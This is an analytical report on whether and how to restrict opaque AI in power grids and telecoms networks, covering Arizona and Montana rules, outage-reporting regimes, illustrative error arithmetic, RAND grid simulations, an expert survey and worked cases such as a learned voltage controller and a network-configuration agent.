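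Arizona's inquiry could reveal opaque AI before anything goes wrong, which few other US measures are designed to do. But it relies on what utilities know about their own systems. A utility that has never made an inventory of its AI could answer honestly and still leave out a model its supplier had added. The commission's announcement also only "requests" that utilities take part, although *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need To Prove* (2026), in the trade publication EEPower, describes it as directing them to.

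Opening a docket doesn't stop anyone using AI, but a commission also decides which costs a utility can recover from customers. It could refuse to let a utility recover the cost of a system the utility can't explain. EEPower lists cost recovery among the inquiry's main subjects.

Montana has gone slightly further by passing a law, the *Right to Compute Act* (Montana Legislature, 2025). It applies when a "critical" AI system wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility. After deploying the system, the company using it must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan written under federal requirements also counts. The Act sets no deadline and doesn't require the company to show the policy to a regulator.

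The Act's definitions leave large gaps. AI counts as critical only if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the Act doesn't define. The Act excludes AI intended for narrow procedural tasks, preparatory work or spotting deviations from earlier patterns of decisions. It also excludes networking technology, and language tools that give information or recommendations under an acceptable-use policy. A control-room chatbot might therefore not count as critical, however much staff relied on it.

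An earlier version would have been more useful. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as introduced, included the words "requiring shutdown capabilities" in its title. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that companies would have had to be able to disable the AI's control and restore human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed this requirement and kept only the policy.

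The Act may make it harder for Montana to restrict opaque AI. If a government restriction on the private use of computing infringes rights to property or expression, it must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Requiring a facility to write a risk policy counts as such an interest. A state agency that wanted to ban a particular model would have to justify the ban separately, and the model's opacity might not be enough.

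### Telecoms rules on outages and emergency calls

Telecoms regulators have more detailed rules about failure than about the technology behind it.

| Jurisdiction | Reporting an outage | Emergency calls |
|---|---|---|
| EU | An early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and normally a final report a month later | Providers must take all necessary measures to keep emergency access uninterrupted |
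| United Kingdom | Providers must tell Ofcom, the regulator, about significant failures | Providers must take all necessary measures to keep emergency access uninterrupted |
| United States | Mobile and landline companies notify the FCC of large outages within two hours and normally send a final report within 30 days | Companies must also warn affected 911 centres, generally within 30 minutes |
| Australia | Companies must notify customers and authorities of major outages | Companies must provide access to 000, and check on people whose calls failed in a major outage |
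| Canada | An interim order from 2023 requires notice within two hours and a detailed report within 14 days | Companies must provide access to 911 |

The EU deadlines come from the NIS2 Directive, a cyber security law that also covers electricity companies. National laws put it into effect, so details differ between countries. Regulators revise these rules fairly often, so an operator should check the current thresholds.

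In the United States, telecoms companies commonly have to report an outage if it lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect 900,000 user-minutes, for example 30,000 people for half an hour. A model that caused hundreds of smaller faults might never reach that threshold. Failures that affect 911 have separate triggers, which matter because a fault like Optus's could block emergency calls while ordinary calls went through.

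None of these reporting rules specifically requires a company to say whether AI caused an outage, so even a prompt and accurate report may not mention it. Crichton and colleagues found that companies in the United States have established channels for sharing information about cyberattacks but none for AI failures. Participants at their workshop were also unclear about what counts as an AI incident or when to report one.

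The UK rules give a regulator the best chance of finding an opaque system early. The Communications Act 2003, as amended in 2021, requires telecoms companies to identify and reduce risks to their networks' availability and performance, and lets Ofcom assess whether they are doing so. Ofcom could use this power to ask what would happen if an energy-saving model misread a flood, but it would have to think of the question itself.

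UK ministers can also restrict the use of equipment or services from a supplier they have designated as a threat to national security, as they did with the Chinese company Huawei. This power can be used to remove a supplier's products from working networks, but it wouldn't cover an opaque model from a supplier that poses no such threat.

Elsewhere, regulators rely mostly on the threat of punishment. Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million in 2024 after a failure of the UK's emergency call service, and Australia's regulator is suing Optus over its 2025 outage. Penalties like these give an operator a good reason to test AI that could block emergency calls. They do less to reveal a model that has never failed, and an operator can't test a model it doesn't know about.

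### Who should see the details

Operators can reasonably object to publishing how their AI works. An attacker who knew which sensors an anomaly detector relies on, and how large a change it ignores, could design false readings to get past it. Competitors could copy a valuable model. Mondaq warns that a power company can endanger its trade secrets by giving operational data to an AI supplier without contractual protection, and publishing that data would put them at greater risk.

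An opinion article in EEPower, written from the industry's side, proposes that utilities tell regulators, but not the public, what an AI system does, what decisions it can make, how well it has performed and what its logs show. Utilities would file sensitive material confidentially for review by people with clearance. The article points out that NERC already handles other sensitive infrastructure details this way, and argues that a utility shouldn't use "proprietary" as an excuse for failing to account for a decision.

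That answers most of the security objection, but the article goes too far when it says regulators don't need to know how a system is built. Suppose a demand forecasting model has performed well for three years, but its training data ends before several large data centres opened nearby. Its record would look reassuring until those data centres changed how much power they used. A regulator would need to know the period and conditions the training data covers, though it probably wouldn't need the model's code.

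Confidential review also depends on the regulator having staff who can understand what they receive. A small commission could end up with model documents that nobody there has read. Other operators, who may be running the same model, won't hear about a near miss that is reported only in confidence.

Under its outage rules, the FCC presumes that the reports companies file are confidential, yet it published a detailed account of AT&T's 2024 outage, including the failures in review and testing. A regulator could make a similar compromise for AI, keeping sensor details and model files private while publishing what went wrong and which other operators might be at risk.

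Before a failure, a one-line entry in a public register could show what each system does, whether it can act without approval and what takes over if it stops. That information would probably not help an attacker. ERCOT has already published the number and types of models behind its forecasts, and TenneT allowed a detailed study of the tool in its control room. Operators that disclose this much have little basis for claiming that a register entry would endanger the grid.

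## Whether using less AI lowers the likelihood of severe harm

Using less AI makes a power grid or telecoms network safer only if the AI makes more uncaught harmful errors than whatever replaces it. Withdrawing an opaque system removes its errors, but whatever takes over its work will make errors too. A register entry showing that an operator uses an opaque system is therefore not enough to tell whether the public would be safer without it.

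### Counting the errors that nobody catches

Suppose a grid operator makes 10,000 switching decisions a year. An AI system gets 0.5% of them dangerously wrong, and staff catch 60% of those errors before they do any harm. When staff make the decisions themselves they get 1% wrong, but their colleagues catch 90% of the errors. The number of uncaught errors is

N × e × (1 − c),

where N is the number of decisions, e the share that are dangerously wrong and c the share of those errors that someone catches.

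| Arrangement | Errors a year | Share caught | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes every decision | 50 | 60% | 20 |
| Staff make every decision | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| AI and staff make half each | 75 | 80% | 15 |
| AI makes every decision, with better checks | 50 | 95% | 2.5 |

These figures are invented, and no grid or telecoms operator appears to have published real ones. In this example the AI is twice as accurate as the staff but does twice as much damage, so a supplier's accuracy figure isn't enough to decide whether to use it. Withdrawing the AI completely would halve uncaught errors. Withdrawing it from half the decisions would cut them by only a quarter, because the staff who took over would make mistakes too.

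Better checks would help far more than either, if the operator could achieve them. At five minutes per decision, checking all 10,000 properly would take about 830 hours, or roughly half of one person's working year. The operator could instead add an action limit, which would have to block seven of every eight errors that staff now miss. If neither is practical, the operator can't count on the 2.5 in the table and should compare 20 with 10.

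An older program, written as a set of rules, could also replace the AI. Suppose it gets 2% of decisions wrong, but staff catch 97% of its errors because they have seen the same kinds for years. Of its 200 errors a year, only 6 would go uncaught, fewer than with either the AI or the staff working alone.

Staff may also be worse at the work than they were before they used AI. If years of relying on it have doubled their error rate to 2%, they will leave 20 errors uncaught, and withdrawing the AI won't help until they have practised. Colleagues who review the work may catch fewer than 90% of errors. At Optus, three reviewers missed the mistake that blocked emergency calls.

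The benefit of using less AI also depends on which decisions the operator takes away from it. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions come during storms. The AI would leave 16 errors uncaught in storms and 4 at other times, while staff would leave 4 in storms and 6 at other times. If staff took over only during storms, the total would be 8 uncaught errors, compared with 20 if the AI made every decision, 10 if staff did, and an average of 15 if staff took over a random half.

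The pattern could easily be the reverse. Stewart and colleagues argue that overworked staff are more likely to misread a complicated situation, and staff have the most work during storms. An operator that plans to switch its AI off in emergencies should therefore first test its staff in simulated emergencies without the AI.

### What opacity does to the comparison

Staff can catch a bad recommendation because either the recommendation or the reason for it looks wrong. An opaque system hides the reason, so staff can judge only the recommendation. Suppose a fault-location tool relies heavily on a sensor that staff know is broken, and it places a fault in section three. Staff who can see that the tool relied on that sensor will ignore its answer even if the answer looks plausible, but staff who see only the answer may send a crew to section three.

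In the example, staff catch 30 of the AI's 50 errors because the output looks wrong. If they could also follow the AI's reasoning, and this helped them catch half of the other 20, then 10 errors would remain uncaught, the same number as when staff work alone. In that case, opacity would account for all 10 of the extra errors that go uncaught when staff use the opaque AI.

That argument is plausible, but the effect it describes is unmeasured. Stewart and colleagues list related risks, such as staff losing track of the situation when they can't interpret an AI's decisions, and doing fewer manual checks until a hidden fault becomes critical. They give no measurements of either risk. Explanations of an AI's decisions can also mislead staff as well as help them.

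Opacity also makes the AI's error rate harder to know. An operator usually has years of records of its staff's mistakes, though it may never have counted them. For a new opaque product, it may have only the supplier's claims. Suppose the operator thinks the true error rate could equally well be 0.1%, 0.5% or 2%. If 60% of errors are caught, the AI would leave 4, 20 or 80 uncaught errors a year. The average is about 35, well above the middle figure of 20, because the highest figure is much further from the middle than the lowest is. An operator that plans around its middle estimate will therefore underestimate the risk.

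Testing could resolve much of this. If the AI ran alongside the live system and made no errors in 3,000 decisions, that would suggest an error rate of no more than about 0.1%, or at most 4 uncaught errors a year, compared with the staff's 10. The trial would take less than four months at this operator's pace. An error-free result would justify using the AI in the conditions tested, even if nobody could explain its outputs, but only until the supplier replaced the model.

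An operator can also wait for other companies to find the problems. Stewart and colleagues note that early adopters are the ones harmed by poor implementations and immature models. Waiting is sensible for a small utility that can't run its own trials, provided the early adopters publish what went wrong. Most don't, and if nobody is collecting that evidence, a utility that waits three years will learn little.

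### When a few errors matter more than many

The count gives every error the same weight, although some errors do more harm than others. Stewart and colleagues describe how Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, cuts power in high winds and drought so that its lines can't start wildfires. They also mention a case in Utah where staff had to disable equipment, cutting power to more than 800 homes, because a woman had climbed onto a live transformer. In both situations the dangerous error would be to leave the power on, but an operator that judged its AI by the number of customers disconnected would record that error as a success.

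Errors that happen together can be much worse than the same number spread over a year. If staff make 10 uncaught errors a year at unrelated times, two will fall within the same hour less than once a century. A grid that follows the N-1 rule can usually absorb errors one at a time. An AI system that averages 2.5 errors a year might make none for ten years and then 25 in one evening, because the same unfamiliar weather causes errors everywhere it is used. The AI system could therefore cause a blackout when the staff would not, even though it makes fewer errors on average.

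Colleagues' errors aren't always independent, since they share training and procedures, but people rarely all make the same mistake in the same minute, as copies of one model can. An operator that wants to prevent severe harm might therefore reasonably choose an arrangement with more errors in total, if those errors are small and scattered. It would be accepting more short power cuts to reduce the chance of a long one, and it should tell its regulator this.

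### What happens as more companies adopt AI

A company that compares its own AI with its own staff won't learn what happens when many companies on the same grid adopt AI. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a US research organisation, simulated this in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*.

Their simulated grid has two types of company. Generators decide how much electricity to produce, and load aggregators, which manage electricity use for groups of customers, decide how much to take. Each company tries to maximise its own payoff, and all of them lose out when production and consumption don't match. The researchers score the grid as a whole by

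aggregators' benefits − generators' costs − λ × mismatch,

where the mismatch is the gap between production and consumption, and λ is a number large enough to make that gap expensive.

At each step, the simulation disconnects some companies at random, to imitate communications failures, and picks one company to reconsider its decision. If that company is still connected, it chooses among its options partly by chance. The probability of each option is proportional to

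exp(T × payoff),

so better options are more likely, and a higher T makes the company choose the best one more often.

The researchers modelled four advantages that AI might give a company, one at a time. In the most important version, companies with AI could consider every possible level of production or consumption, while the others could consider only levels near their current one. In the other versions, AI let companies decide more often, made them half as likely to lose communications, or made them more likely to choose the best option. The researchers gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 companies of each type, and also tried giving it to only one type. They ran each combination 50 times, for 1,000 steps each.

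Only the wider choice of options caused trouble. With a few adopters, the grid's score rose to nearly the best possible level and mostly stayed there, although it rose very slowly when only one company of each type had AI. With more adopters, the score rose faster, but more of the runs then fell to a poor equilibrium, a state that persisted even though everyone would have been better off in a different one. In the researchers' copy of the original model, no run that reached this state recovered.

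Restricting the choices prevented the fall but left the grid worse off than having a few unrestricted adopters. The researchers limited companies with AI to options near their current one, as other companies already were, but let them keep their other advantages. On a scale where 0 is the best possible score and −100 is the poor equilibrium, the restricted grid settled at about −22, while a grid with a few unrestricted adopters ended at about −0.3. The researchers suggest that a somewhat wider but still limited choice might match or beat that score, though they didn't test it.

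A long list of options can be dangerous. Suppose that a company is a twentieth as likely to choose each inferior option as the best one. With four inferior options, it will choose the best one about 83% of the time. With 50, it will do so only about 29% of the time, and some of the inferior options may be far from what it was doing before. In the simulation, companies without AI steadied the grid because their mistakes were small, and the next company could usually compensate for a small mistake. After a large mistake, the next company might be of the wrong type, might not be able to change its output enough, or might make another mistake.

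This is weak evidence about real grids. The paper hasn't been formally peer reviewed, and the researchers couldn't fully reproduce the earlier model they built on. Their copy had a high-scoring state near zero that the original didn't report, possibly because they lacked its code or used different starting conditions. The simulation also can't represent an overloaded line or a cascading failure, so a low score means an inefficient grid, not a blackout. The paper is inconsistent about whether the steadiest mix had three or six AI adopters of each type, so it isn't a reliable source for a safe number of adopters.

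The bigger problem is that the simulation shows the danger of letting many companies make large, sudden changes, whether or not AI chooses them. A readable program with the same freedom would have behaved in the same way. In the original model, no company had AI and every company could consider all its options. Tapia and colleagues let the companies with AI keep that freedom and restricted the others. Their copy of the original model, without AI, also tended to end up in the poor equilibrium once it had left the best state.

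The simulated grid did best when a few companies had AI and the rest didn't, but later accounts of the simulation could lead a reader to conclude that everyone should adopt it. A RAND article says that companies without AI struggled to make sense of the others' unexpected moves, but the simulated companies don't try to understand each other. Stewart and colleagues, who appear to be describing the same work, write that decisions can become misaligned if some operators have AI and others don't.

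Even so, the simulation is a good reason for regulators not to judge AI one company at a time. The twelfth company to adopt AI may not do well even if the first three did, because fewer companies will be left to absorb a large mistake. The simulation also suggests that restricting what AI can do might work as well as restricting how many companies use it. The researchers recommend human oversight, or using AI only where its outputs can't have a disproportionate effect on the grid.

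### What a utility gives up by not using AI

Stewart and colleagues also rank the harm a utility might suffer by not using AI, with the same criteria they apply to AI errors.

| Use of AI | Harm if the AI goes wrong | Harm of not using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Moderate to high | High |
| Managing power cuts | Not among their worked examples | Moderate |
| Autonomous grid control | Highest | Moderate |
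| Predictive maintenance | Lowest | Low |

They rank fault detection high because, without AI, power cuts may spread further and last longer, and staff working by hand may not keep up when many lines fail at once. A fallen or overheating line could also start a wildfire if it is detected too slowly. They say that managing power cuts without AI could lead to longer interruptions, higher costs and a loss of public trust. For autonomous control, they worry that the grid will become too complicated for people to manage in real time.

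The comparison supports using less AI most clearly for autonomous control, where an AI error could do more harm than going without AI. Fault detection has the clearest case for using AI, at least as a tool that advises staff. In predictive maintenance, the risk of severe harm is low with or without AI, so a utility can decide mostly on cost.

These rankings are judgements too, and some are debatable. The authors warn that without predictive maintenance, unnoticed wear could lead to catastrophic failures, but they still rank the harm as low, which again makes sense only if inspections continue. They also mostly compare AI with people working by hand. A utility that rejects an AI controller would normally keep its relays and other conventional automation, so going without AI could do less harm than they suggest. Much of their argument also concerns a future, more complicated grid rather than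 the one a utility runs today.

The rankings also leave out how often each kind of harm would happen, which can change whether using less AI reduces harm overall. Suppose an AI controller would cause a regional blackout once a century, cutting off 5 million customers for ten hours. That averages 500,000 customer-hours of lost power a year. Without the controller, the utility would take an hour longer to restore power to 10,000 customers in each of 20 storms a year, which adds up to 200,000 customer-hours. The utility should then do without the controller. But if the controller would cause a blackout only once in 500 years, its average falls to 100,000 customer-hours a year, and customers would lose more hours of power without it.

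The two options do equal harm on average if the AI controller causes one blackout every 250 years. No realistic test could show that a controller is that safe, so a utility that adopts one for its better average is relying on a figure nobody can check. Going without the controller has a known drawback, longer power cuts after storms, but it removes one possible cause of a regional blackout. That seems the better choice for a utility mainly concerned with severe harm, unless slow manual work could let a small failure spread. In that case, the utility should consider conventional automation before AI for tasks like connecting equipment, which Spanish staff had to do by hand in 2025.

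Caution alone isn't enough reason to use less AI, because grids that use little AI also fail. CSIS reports that service interruptions on the US grid have increased over the past decade, particularly because of extreme events, while even the most mature uses of AI are not yet widespread there. AI weather models can help utilities decide where to trim trees and station repair crews before a storm. A wrong prediction might send a crew to the wrong town, but a utility can limit the damage by keeping some crews in reserve. Refusing to use the models this way because they are opaque would probably make people less safe.

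Other uses of AI mainly save money. According to CSIS, congestion on transmission lines costs the United States more than $20 billion a year, because operators have to run expensive power stations when cheaper electricity can't get through. AI can estimate from the weather how much current each line can safely carry, which is often more than the fixed limit allows. A utility that doesn't use it will leave some capacity idle and its customers will pay more, but it gives up little safety on an ordinary day because the fixed limits are deliberately conservative. In hot, still weather, however, a line may be able to carry less than usual, and a fixed limit could be too high.

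### A cold week in Europe

In another RAND project, researchers modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe to estimate roughly what three uses of AI could add when a grid is under strain, according to RAND's article.

| Use of AI | Effect on reserves | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings to use less energy | More than doubled them | Cut average costs by about 10% |
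| Moving electricity use to cheaper times of day, such as running a washing machine in the evening | Improved them and prevented sharp swings in demand | Little effect on prices |
| Controlling wind turbines automatically | RAND's article gives no figure | Almost no savings |

Doubling reserves could prevent some blackouts. With 2 gigawatts in reserve instead of 1, the grid in the earlier forecasting example could have lost its 1.3-gigawatt power station without disconnecting anyone. A regulator that banned AI from buildings to prevent one kind of blackout might make another kind more likely.

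The largest benefits came from AI on the customer's side of the electricity meter. *The use of AI for improving energy security* (Van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence that AI on the grid's side was effective, but cautions that its method may have missed an effect. The paper appears to describe the same research. Its model gives a grid operator no reason to put opaque AI in its control room. The operator could keep AI out of switching and protection and still benefit from buildings that use less electricity.

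AI in buildings can also cause harm. Buildings that share software could all raise their demand at once, like the home batteries in the earlier example, and use up the extra reserve. RAND warns that an AI system might divert energy away from older, less efficient homes to improve the grid's performance. In a bitterly cold week, that could endanger their residents. An operator shouldn't count the whole reduction as reserve until it has tested what happens when the software fails. Whoever runs the software should set a minimum temperature that the software can't override.

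These are modelled results for one week, so they don't show how the tools would perform in a heatwave or on another continent. Ordinary thermostats and timers could probably provide part of the benefit, so an operator going without AI would lose less than the table suggests. Van Soest and colleagues also found that combining several uses of AI wouldn't necessarily improve energy security in every respect. An operator therefore can't calculate what it would lose by giving up all the tools just by adding up their separate benefits.

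### What experts think of restriction

Expert opinion offers some support for restricting AI, but restriction isn't the measure experts favour most. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed experts about large models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. Of the 303 people invited, 76 gave complete responses. Only about eight respondents specialised in critical infrastructure, and about six worked in industry.

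The survey listed 27 measures that AI developers could take. Respondents rated how far they agreed that each measure "would effectively reduce" four types of risk, including disruption to critical sectors. They were to assume that the law required the measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it.

Two of the measures restricted use directly. "Prohibiting high-stakes applications" meant that a developer would forbid such uses in its terms and check who its customers were. "Capability restrictions" meant limiting a deployed model's risky abilities, such as acting with a high degree of autonomy or using other software. Uuk and colleagues describe the responses to prohibition as mixed. Prohibition ranked higher when respondents chose the ten measures that would work best together. Respondents may have seen it as a useful addition to other safeguards, but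 Uuk and colleagues warn that such differences may just reflect inconsistent answers.

Neither restriction was among the eight measures the authors recommend as priorities. Agreement was stronger for measures that reveal problems:

| Measure | Agreement, from the lowest to the highest of the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
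| Independent audits before release | 62–87% |
| Filtering dangerous inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
| Stopping development or release when a model crosses a risk threshold set by an outside body | 51–78% |

The last of these is also a restriction, but it depends on evidence about the model. One of the 15 people who tried an earlier version of the survey at a conference commented that audits are powerful only if a model that fails can't go into service. For a grid, that would mean testing a controller against agreed limits and withdrawing it if it failed, rather than banning all controllers in advance.

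The survey can't show whether a grid or telecoms operator should use less AI. It covered developers of general-purpose models, while much of the AI in power grids and telecoms networks consists of smaller models built for one task. The assumption of good enforcement also makes a prohibition look more effective, since a developer may not know that a customer has connected its chatbot to a control room. Respondents judged only whether each measure would reduce risk, not what people would lose by it. Uuk and colleagues stress that agreeing a measure would reduce risk doesn't necessarily mean supporting its adoption.

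No published survey appears to cover whether control-room staff think using less AI would make their networks safer. The closest is an International Energy Agency survey, cited by CSIS, in which grid operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred software that advises. That would limit the AI's authority while keeping it in use.

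## Choosing a restriction and carrying it out

Limiting AI to advice, as those grid operators preferred, is one of five restrictions that an operator can adopt or a regulator might impose on an industry. From strongest to weakest, they are a ban on AI in certain functions, a ban on opaque models only, a delay until specified evidence exists, permission to advise but not to act, and a cap on how much of a network one model may control. The strongest restriction isn't always the safest, because whatever replaces the AI also makes errors.

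### Five restrictions and the ways around them

A restriction could ban all AI from a class of functions, such as opening or closing transmission breakers. No model could then switch a line by itself, and an auditor wouldn't have to judge whether a model is explainable. The ban wouldn't prevent indirect harm, because a bad forecast could still leave the grid short of reserves, and staff could still open the wrong breaker on a chatbot's advice.

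People may break such a ban without knowing it. A supplier could add a trained model to a relay in a software update, so the ban should require suppliers to declare any AI in anything that performs the banned function. Staff can also break the ban on purpose. An engineer on a night shift could describe an alarm to a chatbot on a personal phone and then type its answer into the control system, and the log would show an ordinary human command. Blocking AI websites on company computers wouldn't prevent this. It would probably help more to give staff an approved tool for permitted work and to ask them, without threat of punishment, what else they use.

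A ban on only opaque models would prevent failures that nobody can diagnose, while letting operators keep models their engineers can read. It wouldn't stop a readable model from being wrong, and it would rule out some opaque tools that work better, such as a good detector of fallen wires. A supplier could evade the ban by attaching an attribution program to a neural network and calling the result explainable. The operator should therefore test that claim, for example by having an engineer who didn't build the model predict what it will do in 20 unfamiliar cases, such as a sensor stuck at zero, before running them. If the predictions are mostly wrong, the model is opaque to the people who have to use it.

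Delaying deployment until evidence exists catches faults that show up in testing, but not the rare ones that testing misses. The delay works only if the evidence required is specific. In a fictional example, CISA describes a company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. Those targets are measurable, but the example also includes a requirement that false alarms be "rare", which a supplier and a control room could interpret very differently.

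The electricity industry is working on a common format for such evidence. In August, EPRI (2026), a US research institute for the industry, announced a project named SAFERai.power. It will sort AI uses into tiers, define levels of autonomy and provide templates for evidence from suppliers and the companies using their products. More than 25 founding members, including regulators, are contributing. The project's stated purpose is to help companies expand their use of AI responsibly, so a regulator could use its templates but should set the pass marks itself.

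Companies can evade a delay by calling a live system a pilot and extending it year after year. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a supplier can also update the model after approval without the utility's change process detecting it. An approval should therefore name the exact model and expire when the model changes.

Letting the model advise but not act keeps a person between it and the equipment. This restriction doesn't help if that person accepts bad advice, and someone can undo it by writing a script that carries out every recommendation. The operator can make such a script harder to set up by using the network design CISA prefers, which sends data from operational technology to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back.

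A cap on how much equipment one model controls limits the damage if that model is faulty. An operator can use the N-1 rule to set the cap by counting everything the model controls as a single component. Suppose a grid can survive a sudden change of 1.3 gigawatts, and one supplier's software controls home batteries that can each charge or discharge at 5 kilowatts. An error that switched them all from charging to discharging would shift the grid's balance by 10 kilowatts per battery, so the software should control no more than 130,000 batteries.

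Even under a cap, a model can kill someone by making one fallen wire live. Two suppliers could also sell the same model under different names. Comparing the hashes of their model files would reveal identical copies, but not different models trained on the same flawed data. Stewart and colleagues argue that no AI agent should have sole responsibility for a critical function, and suggest backing it up with models of different designs or with conventional controls. Conventional controls are the better backup here because they don't learn from the same data.

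### Where others have drawn the line

The most detailed restriction comes from *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing by a working group of the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, which is part of the International Society of Automation. The group included ABB, Hitachi, Honeywell and Schneider Electric, which sell control systems, along with people from NERC and Idaho National Laboratory. The briefing is not an official ISA position.

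The group proposes "bright-line" criteria that depend on the type of AI and on how critical the controlled system is.

| Criticality of the controlled system | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest, where a failure could start a cascading outage | May guide staff, but a person decides | May act alone |
| Middle | May suggest actions, but a person decides | May act alone |
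| Lowest | May take limited actions alone | May act alone |

The group draws its bright line between the highest and middle levels. But under its own table, generative AI can't act alone at the middle level either, so in practice the rule changes between the middle and lowest levels.

The distinction between the two types of AI rests on determinism, which means giving the same output for the same input. The group argues that engineers can test deterministic machine learning well enough to let it act, while generative AI is too variable. For an opaque model, however, repeatability mainly makes testing easier. A neural network can be deterministic and still open the wrong breaker every time a certain kind of storm arrives. Developers can make a language model's answers much more repeatable by removing the randomness they usually build in, but this wouldn't make the answers any more correct.

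The line would miss one of the briefing's invented cases. Jim follows his AI assistant's advice when he sets how much power an electric-vehicle charging station may draw. The advice relies on a machine-learning forecast that turns out to be wrong, and the station overloads the local power line, which disconnects. Jim made the decision himself, so nobody broke the rules in the table. The briefing proposes checking such settings automatically against live grid data, which would help whether the bad number came from an AI or from Jim.

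CISA and its partners instead single out safety decisions, which they say language models "almost certainly should not" make, because the models may be unreliable and can produce plausible but false information. By safety they mean physical safety, so the statement would cover a decision to restore power to a line that may have fallen into the street, but not most maintenance schedules. They don't say whether a language model may advise the person who decides.

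CISA and the ISA group agree fairly closely about language models, but not about other kinds of machine learning. The ISA group would let these other kinds act alone on the most critical systems, whereas CISA advises limiting how far any AI actively controls equipment without a person involved. CISA's advice is safer for opaque models when staff have time to intervene. When staff have only a fraction of a second, they can't help, so the choice is between a learned model with strict limits and conventional automation.

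Governments have tended to favour supervision over bans. California's Senate voted 37–0 for SB 833, which would have required human oversight when state agencies use AI to run critical infrastructure, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). Because it applied only to state agencies, the bill would not have covered the privately owned utilities that run much of the state's grid. It has not become law, and CalMatters' tracking page, *SB 833* (2025), lists it as held in committee on 13 August 2026.

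Companies often limit their use of AI without formally banning it. Verdantix's *Market Insight* reports that utilities still make limited use of AI for real-time autonomous control because of security, regulatory and operational risks. PJM abandoned two AI experiments that did not control equipment, but it did so for practical reasons, not because they were dangerous. A company that removes a tool from its control room has little reason to announce it, so public examples don't reliably show how often this happens.

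Other organisations are moving AI closer to grid control. NESO, which runs Britain's electricity system, is working with Alphabet's Tapestry project on software to improve the instructions its control room sends to power stations, wind farms and batteries. It has a separate project on verification and validation. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools for grid operations and real-time support for staff.

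### Lines that age badly

One objection to a fixed limit is that AI keeps improving. A rule written for this year's models could prevent people from using a much better one in three years, and the rule may never be updated.

The ISA group describes a similar case in nuclear power. American plants once relied on circuit boards that engineers could test thoroughly. By the early 2010s, plants had replaced them with processors running well over 20,000 lines of software, and some engineers consider 20,000 lines the limit for formal proof. Companies offered performance tests instead of proof, and the nuclear regulator eventually approved the upgrades. Insisting on full proof would have kept the old circuit boards in service indefinitely. For some extremely high-impact systems, engineers also put the complicated device inside a simpler one that they could test fully.

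A restriction can avoid this problem if it includes the conditions for lifting it. A ban on AI switching transmission breakers could end when a system has met a stated error rate, separate equipment has blocked a set number of harmful test commands, and staff have shown that they can take over. The rule should also set a review date and keep the ban in force if nobody holds the review. The conditions have to be achievable. A regulator that requires 1.1 million clean trials in real emergencies has imposed a permanent ban and should describe it as one.

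Trust is a poor condition for relaxing checks on AI. Stewart and colleagues suggest that utilities could relax some automatic checks as trust increases, but trust can grow during a quiet month in which nothing tests the system. The ISA group imagines a control room where staff find their AI tools helpful, come to depend on them and eventually let them operate breakers. Those staff might be right about the tools, but they would have no test result to show it.

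Permission to use AI should have an expiry date too, because an operator may approve a model for 50 sites, then add sites, lose experienced staff and connect new data centres until the original evidence no longer applies.

### A learned voltage controller

Suppose a transmission company wants a reinforcement-learning controller to switch shunt reactors and adjust transformers at 40 substations. The company should not let the controller act, even though Stewart and colleagues name voltage control as a suitable task for reinforcement learning and the controller could act alone under the ISA criteria if its behaviour is repeatable.

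The worst error could black out a region. Limiting each device separately wouldn't prevent that, because voltages at neighbouring substations affect each other. Staff couldn't intervene in time if the collapse were as fast as the one in Spain and Portugal.

The company could also use conventional relays, which are simpler. Each one connects a reactor when voltage stays above a set level for a few seconds, and an engineer can read its settings. The company would have to stagger the delays, because 40 reactors connecting at once could push voltage too low. If these relays handle emergencies, the learned controller's main remaining benefit is to waste less electricity on ordinary days. The company can get some of that benefit by letting the controller recommend settings a few hours ahead, which gives staff time to simulate them.

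Three results together should reverse the decision:

- In replays of real high-voltage events that the controller never trained on, including the one in Spain, it keeps voltage within limits where well-designed conventional relays fail.
- A separate program that simulates every command before passing it on blocks 300 harmful test commands in a row.
- The simulated grid survives when every device under the controller moves to its worst setting at once.

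The last test also sets the cap. If the grid survives the test with four substations but not with five, the cap is four. If the conventional relays do just as well in the replays, the company has no safety reason to let the controller act, however good its record.

The same controller could reasonably act alone on a local line serving a few hundred homes if the equipment physically can't move voltage outside the permitted range.

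### An agent that changes mobile-network settings

Suppose a mobile operator has a language-model agent that turns engineers' requests into commands for 5,000 radio sites and the core network. The operator should let the agent write the commands but not send them.

The agent would work on a copy of the network's settings and have no account on live equipment. An engineer would check each change it drafts, and conventional software would then send the change to a few sites before the rest. The operator should limit the number of drafts to what its staff can check properly. For example, one engineer with five hours a night could check 60 drafts at five minutes each.

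Engineers should write changes to the core routers and emergency-call settings themselves. The most dangerous mistake in such a change may be a missing step, as it was at Optus, and reviewers can easily overlook one in a tidy draft.

This decision makes repairs slower. The agent could probably fix some faults at three in the morning before an engineer had read the draft, and customers would have worse service while they waited for the engineer. For most faults at a single site, the delay is tolerable because neighbouring sites can carry some of the traffic.

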